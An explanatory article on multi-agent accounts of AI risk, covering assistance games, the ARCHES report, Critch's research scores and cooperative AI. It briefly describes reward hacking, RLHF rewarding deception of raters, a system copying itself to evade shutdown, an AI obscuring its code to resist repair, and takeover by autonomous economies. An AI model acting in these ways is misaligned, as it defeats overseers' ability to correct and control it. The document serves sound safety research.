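# Multi-agent accounts of AI risk and what single-agent alignment leaves out

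## What is single-agent alignment, and what does it assume?

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to do what people want. Most technical work on it studies one AI system and its one *principal*, the person or institution it acts for. Starting in 2020, a minority of researchers criticized the assumptions behind this one-to-one model, arguing that it cannot describe some of the ways many AI systems serving many people could do harm.

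Even with one system and one principal, the basic difficulty is that people state their goals badly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example about a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again, without end. It is working correctly, but its designers rewarded the wrong thing. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned of this problem in 1960, when he was considering machines that people could not easily interrupt once they were running.

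### Trying and succeeding

In its broad sense, "alignment" covers everything that keeps the development and use of AI in line with human values. In 2020, Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested giving this broad aim its own name, perhaps "civilizational alignment", because technical researchers usually used "alignment" more narrowly, to mean getting an AI system to try to do what a person or institution wants, or to succeed in doing it. He called the first *intent alignment* and the second *impact alignment*. *Single-agent alignment* is the narrow problem in either form.

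The definition in terms of trying comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who proposed in 2018 to call an AI system aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. He gave the same definition in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, by then calling it intent alignment. It covers motive but not knowledge or skill. If an assistant buys apples because it believes its principal likes them, but the principal prefers oranges, the assistant is mistaken but still aligned by this definition. Christiano regarded motive as the urgent part of the problem. A well-meaning system will make errors but will also try to find out what its principal prefers, while a system whose aims conflict with people's becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable.

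This way of dividing the problem has two drawbacks. First, it is hard to determine what a system is "trying" to do when it acquired its behaviour through training. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet few people have that as their aim in life. Similarly, the training objective is a poor guide to what the trained system aims for. Second, the division treats many problems as matters of competence, including protecting a principal's values from manipulation by other AI systems, so an assistant that does this badly could still count as intent-aligned.

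Other definitions from the same period require more than trying but involve the same two parties. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues wanted agents whose behaviour robustly achieves their user's intentions, referring to a single "user".

### The assistance game

The clearest formal version of the narrow problem is the *assistance game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from their actions. This isn't enough to make a robot helpful, because a robot that adopted the goals it inferred would try to get coffee for itself after watching its owner in the morning. The technique also assumes that the person acts as efficiently as possible, as if no robot were there. This rules out useful teaching, such as slowing down while making coffee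 to show the robot where the spare beans are.

The assistance game has two players, a human and a robot. At the start, chance determines the state of the world and a quantity θ (theta) that encodes what the human wants. The human observes θ, but the robot has only a prior probability for each value θ might take. At each step, both players see the current state and choose an action. The world then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the two actions, and both players receive the same reward, R(state, human's action, robot's action; θ). A solution is a pair of *policies*, rules for choosing each player's actions based on what that player has observed. The best pair maximises the expected sum of rewards over time, with later rewards possibly counting for less. Since the robot can learn about θ only through the human's behaviour, the human has an incentive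 to teach and the robot has an incentive to learn, without any separate reward for doing so.

For example, a human and a robot might make paperclips and staples. The human values p paperclips and q staples at θp + (1 − θ)q, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially treats every value of θ as equally likely. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

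Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that expected this could conclude only that θ was below 0.5. It would act on the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to this human, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. The human therefore does better to make one of each on the first move, giving up 0.02. In the equilibrium that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute, the human does this whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Starting with one of each earns 51 over the whole game, which in that interval is at least as much as the 92(1 − θ) from starting with two staples or the 92θ from starting with two paperclips.

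What the robot should infer from an action therefore depends on the human's entire policy, including what the human would have done had θ been different. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies this as a distinctive feature of assistance games. For example, if the human makes one of each item, the robot should infer that the human is exactly indifferent between them if the human is ignoring the robot, but only nearly indifferent if the human is teaching it.

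Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that every assistance game, though it has two players, reduces to a decision problem with a single actor. This actor cannot see the full state of the world but can match the result of any pair of policies in the original game. The proof depends on θ being the only private information. When several cooperating actors each hold observations that the others lack, the general problem is exponentially harder. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, the reduction is limited because it treats the human and the robot as if someone could program both to follow an agreed plan. They leave the question of how two independent players settle on matching policies to future work.

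For years researchers solved only toy versions of the problem, with around ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) moved to the building game Minecraft, where the assistant has to work out which house a human wants from the human's moves. There are more than 10^400 possible goals. On unfamiliar houses, a computer model of a human player working alone completed about 71% of the house and placed or broke 200 blocks. With the new assistant, it completed about 80% and needed 158 such actions. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method gave essentially no help, apparently because most of its guesses early in training were wrong and it learned to build almost nothing. Real players also needed fewer actions with the new assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

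Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training AI assistants. In that method, people rate a system's responses, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. Raters can be fooled, so the method can reward deception. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the human wants, regardless of what the human believes about the result. In theory, this removes the incentive to deceive, but a developer still needs an accurate model of how people behave, and a Minecraft house is a far more definite goal than most things people want.

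In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an assistance game repeated over T rounds, still with one human and one assistant ten years after the original paper. Their learning algorithms guarantee the pair 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward that the best joint policies would have achieved in hindsight, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4) and so becomes negligible per round as T increases. They also prove that guaranteeing a better fraction is computationally intractable.

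### Why research began with one person and one system

The plainest reason to start with one system and one person is that this is the simplest case. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a report on research that might lower the risk of human extinction, describe alignment as the "first and simplest prerequisite" for bringing highly intelligent AI systems into society safely. If nobody can get one system to serve one person, arrangements with more systems or more people are unlikely to go well. Even the simplest case is hard, and in many domains developers still struggle to make a system do what a single person wants. The narrow problem can also seem to cover the worst outcomes, because if an AI system caused human extinction, one could easily say that it had failed to do what people wanted.

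Companies also have a financial incentive to solve single-agent alignment. In a 2020 podcast interview quoted at length in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, Critch argued that a company cannot sell a powerful system that does not do what its buyer wants, so solving this problem becomes profitable at some point. He was less confident that the market would pay for solutions to problems among many people and many systems. His argument is stronger for visible failures than for hidden ones, because a buyer can notice a useless assistant more easily than a subtly deceptive one.

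### What the single-agent picture takes for granted

The assistance game makes the assumptions easy to find, because each of them corresponds to a symbol.

There is only one θ, so there is only one set of preferences. The human knows θ from the start, and it never changes during the game. The principal may be an institution, but only if it behaves enough like a single person. Critch and Krueger count an institution as a single stakeholder when it is so well organised internally that an AI system can model it as one human. A ministry with two feuding departments probably would not qualify. They leave open how to tell when an institution meets this standard.

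In the original game, the human has nothing to gain by deceiving the robot, because they share the same reward. This can change when the robot serves several people who want different things. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) studies a robot that acts for N humans and maximises the sum of their payoffs. The humans first show their preferences by choosing among options, and the robot then acts on what it has learned, so a human may gain by exaggerating. The paper points out that voting theory's impossibility results about designing rules that prevent such manipulation can apply here too. One partial remedy is that a person has to pick an option they like less in order to mislead the robot.

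There is also only one robot, so nobody has to divide the work among several AI systems acting for the same human or keep them from undoing each other's efforts.

The last assumption is that a fixed rule determines how the world changes. The next state depends on the current state, the human's action, the robot's action and chance. Other people and other AI systems can appear only as part of this fixed background, which works tolerably well as long as their behaviour is stable. But if another system is learning and pursuing a goal, it may respond to the robot's policy, and the rule the robot relied on may no longer be correct. Critch makes the related, informal point that when two imperfectly aligned agents interact, they make each other's surroundings more complicated, leaving both with less capacity to consider anyone else.

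Christiano's narrow definition can fairly be read as allowing for other AI systems, since an assistant that is trying to help will take rival systems into account, much as a lawyer prepares for opposing counsel. The theorems and experiments, however, concern the two-player game.

### When payoffs differ

Game theory provides terms for describing situations in which the parties want different things. A *strategy* is a complete plan for what a player will do, so the policies in the assistance game are strategies. For example, suppose two fishing companies share a lake, and each can either hold back so that the fish recover or fish hard. The table gives their profits in millions, company A's first.

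| | B holds back | B fishes hard |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A fishes hard** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A earns 5 by fishing hard and 3 by holding back. If B fishes hard, A earns 1 by fishing hard and 0 by holding back. Fishing hard is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both fish hard and earn 1 each. That outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. It is also *Pareto-inefficient*, meaning that another possible outcome is better for some player and worse for none. If both companies held back, each would earn 3. A game with this structure is called a *prisoner's dilemma*, after a story in which the police offer each of two suspects a lighter sentence for informing on the other.

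An assistance game cannot have this structure. Both players receive the same reward, so the pair of policies with the highest reward is always a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing policy alone. The players may still settle on a worse pair, but not because their interests conflict, as the fishing companies' interests do. The payoffs in the table don't depend on who makes the choices, so they would be the same if each company left the decision to an AI system that served it faithfully.

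### Unipolar and multipolar worlds

How much any of this matters for the long-term future depends partly on how many powerful actors there will be. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world government or a sufficiently dominant AI system could be a singleton. A world with a singleton is *unipolar*. In a *multipolar* world, several AI systems, or several powers equipped with them, have significant power and none dominates. The distinction is about power rather than the number of machines, so a unipolar world could contain millions of AI systems that all answered to one authority.

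Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the term "multipolar scenario", as Raemon and Dakara note in *Multipolar Scenarios*, their entry for the AI Alignment Forum's wiki. Much of the book is about a single system that gains a decisive lead, but one chapter considers what happens if none does. Such a world could arise on its own, or people could choose it to guard against domination by one power. Bostrom observed that predicting how it would develop is harder in one respect, because it requires working out how the agents would interact as well as knowing each agent's goals.

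Bostrom's own analysis was mainly economic. He compared human workers to horses, which carriages and ploughs made more useful before cars and tractors replaced them. If machines could do nearly all human work cheaply, wages might fall below what a person needs to live on, and people would depend on income from capital or on transfers. Digital workers would also be easy to copy, so their numbers could grow until they earned only enough to cover the cost of running them. Bostrom also did not assume that a multipolar world would stay that way. One power might still pull ahead after advanced AI arrived, or the competing powers might form a singleton by treaty.

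## What did the ARCHES report add to the one-person, one-system picture?

When Critch and Krueger wrote ARCHES, they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed human extinction from AI at length. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Critch worked, announced the report on 30 May 2020. It covers twenty-nine research directions, without ranking them, and notes how work on each could backfire. Critch and Krueger did not argue that extinction was likely. They chose to focus on it, rather than on global catastrophes in general, because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad.

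### Prepotence

Bostrom's work on AI risk starts from superintelligence, an intellect much better than the best human minds in practically every field. Critch and Krueger start from a weaker property, which they call *prepotence*. An AI system is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, including through farming and industry, and if no group of people could then stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to. A system can be prepotent even if people can still steer the change.

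A system could become prepotent by doing science and engineering better than all human experts together, by manipulating whole nations, or by copying itself too fast for anyone to respond. The last route doesn't require general intelligence. A virus can kill a large animal without being more intelligent than it, because it only has to get past the immune system.

ARCHES defines an "AI system" as any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate or have the same maker. This matters for the multi-agent case because an economy of machines could be prepotent even if no single machine in it was.

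Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system *misaligned* if humans could not survive its deployment. They think most prepotent systems would be misaligned unless people made an effort to prevent it. Humans need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, clean water and complicated food, while machines already work under the sea and on Mars, so most large changes to the planet would be bad for humans and many would be fatal. They compare an arbitrary prepotent system to an arbitrary planet, which would probably be uninhabitable. Developers do not pick their systems at random, however, and Critch and Krueger accept that the odds of misalignment depend on how much coordinated care goes into the design. They do not try to estimate how much would be enough.

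### Four kinds of delegation

ARCHES describes the relation between people and AI systems as *delegation*, in which people hand over responsibility for a task. It classifies cases by the number of human stakeholders and then by the number of AI systems. The examples in the table come from different parts of the report.

| Kind of delegation | Stakeholders | AI systems | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
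| Single/single | One | One | Telling the system what its user wants |
| Single/multi | One | Several | Shutting down a whole group of systems safely |
| Multi/single | Several | One | Letting a supervising committee talk without the system finding out what it said |
| Multi/multi | Several | Several | Keeping self-driving cars with different passengers from causing traffic jams |

Critch and Krueger preferred "delegation" to "alignment" because "alignment" becomes unclear when there is more than one stakeholder or system. If several stakeholders want different things, it is hard to say what an aligned system would do. If there are several systems, "aligned" could mean that each one serves its own stakeholder or that their combined behaviour is acceptable, and a group of systems could meet the first standard but fail the second.

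For every kind of delegation, ARCHES considers three human abilities. *Comprehension* is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do, and *instruction* is the ability to tell it what to do. *Control* is the ability to keep or regain command of the situation when comprehension and instruction fail, for instance by unplugging the machine. Because Critch and Krueger define all three as human abilities, they don't have to assume that AI systems have beliefs or desires, and they keep attention on the people responsible for those systems.

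Control is the clearest example of why methods for one system may not carry over to many. One doctor can safely take a sick day, but a hospital would be in trouble if all its doctors did so at once. A partial shutdown can be worse than none, as when pilots keep taking off while air traffic controllers are on strike. It is also unclear what "shutting down" a system means if it can first send a copy of its code to another system. Critch and Krueger proposed no specific research on controlling several systems for one stakeholder and left these problems to others.

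### The multiplicity thesis

Critch and Krueger doubted that solving the single/single case first would leave much time to solve the others. Their *multiplicity thesis* holds that, soon after people learn how to delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, there will probably be incentives for other stakeholders to seek a share of control, for someone to replicate the system's capabilities, or both. They give four ways this could happen, and the case for some is stronger than for others.

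Outsiders will want to own or share control of a powerful system because of what it can do, but they may not be able to get it. A government could probably force a company in its own country to share control, while a small country on the other side of the world might have no way to do so.

The system's creators may also split over how to use it, particularly if they never expected to succeed and so never decided. This is more a possibility than a general tendency, because companies have boards and voting rules that let people who disagree act as one stakeholder. If one faction wins outright, the system has a single stakeholder again.

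The creators can make money by selling copies. In a post that November, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) added that buyers provide useful information, that hoarding a powerful technology looks antisocial, and that political elites would be happier if developers shared it. These pressures are real, but an owner whose system could outcompete its customers might do better by keeping it. Critch conceded that he could be wrong about how widely such systems would spread.

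Finally, rival research groups that see what the system can do will have intellectual and commercial reasons to replicate it. This depends least on the first developer, because the rivals do not need its consent. But if the first system became prepotent before the others caught up, their incentive to replicate it might no longer matter.

The incentives therefore follow fairly easily, but a lasting multipolar world is harder to infer, because it also requires that nobody gains a decisive lead and that no authority successfully restricts copying.

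Critch and Krueger expect research on the single/single case to help researchers who study the harder cases. But if the thesis is right, progress on single-agent alignment can also cause problems once it reaches the market. If a company turns a breakthrough into a product and sells it to many customers before anyone understands how the copies will interact, the designers will not have planned for those interactions, and many errors are likely to follow.

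### Three views of whether people would cope

Even so, on the optimistic view that Critch and Krueger describe, people would manage the new situation with ordinary institutions once it arrived, so there is no pressing need to develop technical solutions for multi/multi delegation beforehand. One example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against the chemicals called CFCs, which came only fourteen years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer. Another is the Internet Engineering Task Force, a community without a formal hierarchy that maintains and develops the technical standards computers use to exchange data.

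Internet standards are an easy case, because nearly everyone gains from using the same standard. The two fishing companies in the earlier example have a harder problem, since each gains by breaking an agreement to limit their catch. The Montreal Protocol is a closer comparison, but fourteen years would be a long wait if powerful AI systems spread quickly.

The pessimistic view is that people would struggle to coordinate unless researchers had prepared technical solutions in advance. Critch and Krueger point to the First World War, when military leaders had not worked out how to fight with machine guns and mustard gas, and to the 2010 stock market "flash crash". They ask the reader to imagine that, ten years from now, half of all people can think a thousand times faster than today. Science and diplomacy might speed up enormously, but so might pollution and attempts to seize power.

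The war is good evidence that new technology can advance faster than the people in charge of it can adapt, but weaker evidence for the pessimists' further claim that technical research beforehand would change the outcome.

Critch and Krueger think it is wise to study many stakeholders and many systems in technical detail before the world becomes unstable enough to need the answers. They call this *multi/multi preparedness* and present it as a value judgement, not a forecast of which view will turn out to be right. Their best reason is that societies usually learn from premature deployments by living through them, and nobody could learn that way from extinction. The judgement does not settle how much effort such research deserves compared with work on the single/single case, which a prudent person would also want to finish in time.

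### Tier 1 and Tier 2 risks

ARCHES separates events that would doom humanity (*Tier 1* risks) from the social conditions that make those events more likely (*Tier 2* risks). A Tier 1 event occurs when someone deploys an AI system that humanity cannot survive, or when a system already in use becomes one.

Critch and Krueger sort Tier 1 events by asking about the developers. If no single team was mainly responsible, the event counts as *uncoordinated development*. If there was one team, it may not have recognised that its system was prepotent, or it may have known this but not recognised that the system was misaligned. If the team understood both, the deployment was either involuntary, as in an accident or theft, or voluntary, out of malice, indifference or confusion.

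Uncoordinated development has no counterpart in the single-agent picture. Suppose one group runs a powerful AI system that lacks some key ability. Around the same time, another group publishes an open-source algorithm, and the first group's system learns about it, uses it to acquire the missing ability and becomes prepotent. Neither group built the dangerous system alone, and each may have had good reasons, from its own position, to continue its work. Critch and Krueger compare this to countries that keep emitting carbon despite knowing the possible effects of their combined emissions.

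ARCHES gives a list of Tier 2 conditions, which it does not claim is complete. The first is development races, in which two teams may both understand the dangers and still take resources away from safety because each hopes to get rich or powerful by finishing first. People might also become physically or mentally weaker as machines take over their work, and then mismanage dangerous technologies. Public discussion of the risk might deteriorate through false alarms, party politics or secrecy.

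The remaining condition is economic displacement. Critch and Krueger imagine autonomous corporations that take over finance, manufacturing and mining until they can sustain and expand an economy without people. Humans would then have nothing to trade and so no influence over the corporations. Since nobody in particular would have built this economy, it would also count as uncoordinated development. Critch developed stories of this kind, including one about a "Production Web", in his next post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

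### Research for many stakeholders and many systems

The last four of the twenty-nine directions concern multi/multi delegation. *Capacity oversight criteria* would specify the resources, such as computing power or data, that a group needs to build a prepotent system, so that outsiders know whom to inspect. Some American farming rules work similarly, applying only above a certain level of production or fuel storage. Critch and Krueger warn that published limits could act like speed limits, with many developers staying just below them.

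*Social contract learning* would teach AI systems to respect the norms of the society around them. In one example, Alice offers to have her employer buy widgets from Bob's company at an exorbitant price. Bob's shareholders would gain, but he might refuse because Alice is betraying her own company. An AI assistant that cared only about its principal's interests would have little reason to refuse.

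*Reimplementation security* aims to stop one stakeholder from modifying its own AI system in a way that makes the whole arrangement unsafe. For instance, developers could obscure a program's inner workings so that people can use it but not easily alter it. But an AI system could use the same techniques to keep people from repairing it.

The final direction, *human-compatible equilibria*, is about situations in which nobody has a reason to replace a human with a machine. Critch and Krueger begin with a counterexample. Alice, now a small-business owner, writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors hire firms that specialise in search rankings, so she pays one to design her layout, then to choose her headlines, and finally to write the posts. At each stage she does better by handing over a little more, though nobody forces her to.

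ARCHES describes this mathematically using *program equilibrium*, a concept Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Each player in a game submits a computer program, and the programs play against each other. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player, after seeing the other's program, would gain by replacing her own. This differs from a Nash equilibrium because a player considers replacing the whole decision-maker rather than just changing a choice.

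Suppose each fishing company submits a program that can read the other's code. The program makes its company hold back if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and fish hard otherwise. Both companies then hold back, and each earns 3. If one company switches to a different program, the other fishes hard, and the company that switched earns at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so they can sustain a result that they could not sustain when they chose directly.

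A human-compatible equilibrium involves a human H, a program P that models how the human makes decisions, and an AI system Q. It has to meet two conditions:

- P and Q are in program equilibrium.
- The game between P and Q is an excellent predictor of the game between H and Q.

If both hold, they give some assurance that the relationship between the human and the AI system is stable, because replacing the human would bring no advantage. The strength of that assurance depends on how far everyone, including Q, can rely on P as a model of H.

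Such an equilibrium may not exist in a given game, because the human may be too slow or make worse decisions than software would. People also cannot reveal their minds the way a program can reveal its code. The fishing programs hold back only because each can check the other, and a human could not pass that check. One trivial solution is a game that rewards a player only for being human, and Critch and Krueger ask whether there are any others.

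Requiring exact copies is also very restrictive. Different programs can cooperate if each looks for a proof that the other will cooperate. But one program's reasoning about the other includes the other's reasoning about it, and so on, until the computer runs out of memory. In 2019, Critch showed how to avoid this regress in a prisoner's dilemma with a generalisation of Löb's theorem, a result in logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Critch and Krueger propose trying something similar with one of the programs replaced by a model of a human from cognitive science.

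Even if that worked, the proof would apply to the model, not the person. The definition also doesn't cover the person's well-being, so someone could hold a role that no machine will ever take and still be miserable in it. Critch and Krueger note that the same research could help people build groups of AI systems that interact very stably with one another and badly with humans.

### Critch's scores for research areas

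ARCHES left the ranking of research to others, but in the November post Critch scored ten existing fields by how much new contributions would help existential safety and by how much a person concerned about the problem would learn from each field. He called the scores "entirely subjective" and wrote that he had made essentially no attempt to defer to other researchers. The table gives both scores out of ten. "Zero" means the simplest case in the field has no human stakeholder.

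| Research area | Simplest case | Helpfulness to existential safety | Educational value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changed conditions | Zero/single | 1 | 4 |
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 4 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 | 6 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agency and decisions) | Zero/single | 3 | 8 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Single/single | 4 | 4 |
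| Human-robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 7 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 5 |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7 | 7 |
| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 6 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 3 |

Preference learning means inferring what people want in a form that can guide an AI system, so it is central to single-agent alignment. Critch gave it a score of 1 because he expected companies to use it mainly to model consumers and sell them things. He also thought progress in alignment generally would get powerful systems deployed sooner, leaving less time to negotiate treaties about them.

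Paul Christiano questioned a similar argument about robustness in the comments on Critch's post. If companies release a product as soon as it reaches a fixed level of reliability, better methods let them release it sooner but don't make it safer. But if they weigh reliability against speed and other qualities, some of the improvement reaches the public. Critch replied that reliability dominates these decisions so strongly that he was willing to treat it as the only factor. His lowest scores depend heavily on this empirical claim about how companies behave.

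Critch thought most of the existential risk from AI over the coming decades and centuries would come from the complexity of multi-agent behaviour. He still gave a score of 2 to multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several AI systems together by rewarding them for what they do, because he had doubts about who would use the research. The most likely users were companies that wanted to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines, which might endanger people. He saw more promise in getting separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, since this could prevent destructive conflicts, though the machines might become so good at cooperating with each other that they left humans out. He rated the field's educational value higher because it shows researchers at first hand how hard it is to make a group of agents behave well.

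Later work also proposes using multi-agent reinforcement learning to make a single system safer, which Critch did not discuss when he explained his score. In a 2026 conference talk, *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, Jaques argues that safety training for language models wrongly treats users as a fixed environment, even though they adapt to what the model does. She proposes using multi-agent reinforcement learning to search for a model's weaknesses, and claims that this can produce a provably safe model.

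The scores do not always rise with the number of parties. Interpretability, the study of how to make an AI system's reasoning understandable to people, scores 8 even though its simplest case has one user and one system. Critch thought its most important use might be to let competing institutions and countries see what each other's AI systems were doing, which would make treaties easier to reach.

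Critch gave a score of 7 to computational social choice, the study of algorithms for making group decisions, because he expected aligned systems to make society too fast and complicated for people to monitor. Other algorithms would then have to monitor it, and people would need to agree on the rules those algorithms enforced. He thought leaving such questions to future AI systems was a terrible idea, because people would be less able to check whether the answers made sense.

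Critch based his case for accountability research on a comparison with the pharmaceutical industry. Companies that develop synthetic viruses need authorisation, follow standard safety procedures and undergo outside audits. In 2020, he saw virtually no such public rules for technology companies that experimented with dangerous AI in their own laboratories.

### Governance demands

Critch prefers these fields because of how he thinks technical research affects politics. He used the term *governance demands* for social and political pressure on developers to cause or prevent some effect on society, such as the demand that AI be fair or that it not cause human extinction. Lawmakers and professional bodies rarely impose a requirement that looks technically impossible. A company can plausibly say that nobody could comply if the necessary methods are ten years away, but that excuse is much weaker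 if researchers have already published them or could do so within a year.

Critch therefore wanted computer scientists to anticipate the demands of the next ten to thirty years and start work on solutions early. He called this "legitimizing" a demand and considered it the most important thing a computer scientist could do for existential safety. He added that researchers must not exaggerate how complete their solutions were, even to help the cause.

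Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, objected in the comments on Critch's post that a demand for accountability can be feasible without being good. He argued that many such demands are unjust and do little for existential safety. Established companies, for instance, sometimes capture their regulator and get rules that are lenient towards themselves and strict towards newcomers. Filan still thought that giving more people a say over AI companies would probably reduce the risk of extinction, since nearly everyone wants to survive and outsiders may judge a company's technology less favourably than its own staff do. He wanted researchers to pay more attention to how a form of oversight works than to how many people take part in it.

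## How did cooperative AI become a research field?

In December 2019, five months before ARCHES appeared, the Center on Long-Term Risk began posting a research agenda on AI systems that fail to cooperate. The center is a research organisation with a different concern from the one behind ARCHES. It tries to reduce *s-risks*, the risks of suffering on a cosmic scale. The agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, came out online in instalments and was written mainly by the center's researcher Jesse Clifton. "Transformative" AI means AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

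### An agenda about threats

The Center thought that suffering on this scale could result from malice, accident or conflict, and it ranked conflict among the most important and neglected of these causes. It worried most about threats, and its historical example was the Cold War. An opponent can pressure anyone who cares about the welfare of others by threatening to harm them, and a powerful AI system, or a person using one, might be able to threaten far more harm than anyone can today.

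A threat can be harmful even when every system involved works as intended. An assistant that makes and carries out a threat on its principal's instructions is doing what its principal wants.

The agenda has six parts. The first covers how power will be distributed when transformative AI arrives, and whether some distributions are safer than others. Research on international relations complicates the intuition that a world with one dominant power would be less prone to conflict. Two more parts cover credible promises and threats, and ways of bargaining that avoid destruction. The other three cover experiments with present-day machine learning, people who supervise or operate AI systems, and unsolved problems in the theory of rational choice.

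Rohin Shah, who wrote the research digest Alignment Newsletter, replied to the Center on Long-Term Risk that the agenda made sense mainly for people who think such suffering far outweighs every other risk. An AI system that is indifferent to people has no particular reason to make them suffer rather than get rid of them. Shah accepted that conflict was the most plausible route to deliberate suffering, but he thought indifference was the more likely failure and that other technical research could address it more directly.

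A reader objected that a civilisation spread across galaxies could cause more suffering than has ever occurred on Earth by devoting only 0.01% of its resources to simulations containing suffering. That may be true, but the suffering would arise without conflict, so the point does little to support an agenda about conflict. Another reader gave a better reason for outsiders to care. Many alignment methods keep a person involved in the system's decisions, and their designers need to know when that person will believe an AI system's promises. A researcher at the Center also said he had tried to choose topics valuable to people who did not share its main concern.

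### Open Problems in Cooperative AI

A year later, a much larger institution took up many of the same problems for less alarming reasons. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a field devoted to cooperation and named it cooperative AI. Seven of the eight authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the eighth, Allan Dafoe, led the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford. They wrote a first draft in August 2019 and finished the paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in December 2020.

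The paper defines a cooperation problem as a situation in which agents have opportunities to improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. The agents can be people, machines, organisations or states. Cooperative AI is AI research aimed at helping them find those improvements. It includes building machines that cooperate well, as well as translation tools or better voting systems for people. The paper's two leading examples are self-driving cars sharing a road and governments preparing for a pandemic.

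Researchers had studied groups of interacting programs since the 1970s, and Sarit Kraus argued in 1997 that they should study agents with partly conflicting interests as well as agents on the same side. Dafoe and colleagues thought machine learning had since gone in the wrong direction. Its famous multi-agent successes were in chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, where one side's gain is the other's loss and cooperation is impossible. Such games attract researchers partly because they are mathematically convenient. In a two-player game of this kind, an agent can find a strategy that guarantees it a certain result whatever its opponent does.

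Games of pure conflict are rare, however. If two players each have two options and rank the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and in the great majority the players have some interest in common. Dafoe and colleagues also counted citations, using keywords to sort papers about several agents by the type of game they studied. Pure conflict accounted for around 10–15% of the citations to such work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, compared with 2% in economics. Dafoe and colleagues admit that keywords are a rough guide, and most of the machine learning citations were to work on other types of game. The count therefore supports the claim that machine learning emphasized pure conflict more than economics did, but not that it entirely neglected games with common interests.

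### Four capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues organise the field around understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They explain each with a small game in which the agents fail without it.

*Understanding* means taking account of how others will behave, and of the beliefs and preferences behind their behaviour. Suppose two researchers each choose between problems C and D. The first is happy with either as long as she has a collaborator, while the second prefers C whatever she does. If both choose C, each gets a payoff of 1. But if she doesn't know his preference, she may choose D, which leaves her with 0 and him with 0.5. With the payoffs in the paper, C is better for her only if she thinks he is more than about 52% likely to choose it. Learning that he prefers C is therefore enough to lead her to choose it too.

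In other games, each player can know exactly what the other wants and still not know what the other will do. Two hunters can catch a stag, worth 1 to each, only if they hunt it together. A hunter who hunts the stag alone loses 1.2, and one who hunts a hare gets 0 for certain. *Communication* helps here. If one hunter says "stag" and the other believes it, the other's best response is to hunt the stag too, which gives the speaker a reason to do as she said.

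Talk becomes less useful when interests conflict. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other and each wants the other to swerve. One driver can announce that he will keep going, but the other can pretend not to hear. He needs *commitment*, a way to bind himself that the other driver can see. If she knows he can't swerve, her best response is to swerve.

A commitment that depends on what the other side does is more powerful. If one of the two fishing companies could bind itself to hold back if and only if the other did, the other would earn 3 by holding back and 1 by fishing hard, so it would hold back too. Such commitments are hard to construct because they bind someone to a pattern of behaviour rather than a single act. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of American states that promise to award their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough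 other states promise the same.

*Institutions* are the rules, norms and conventions that shape how people act. For example, users of an early file-sharing network might refuse to share with people who never share. The network's designers can then build that informal norm into the software by slowing downloads for anyone who does not contribute. An institution can also repeat a game or link it to others, so that a player who cheats now is worse off later. Dafoe and colleagues report a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that changing the game in this way is a harder and more important problem than playing a given game well.

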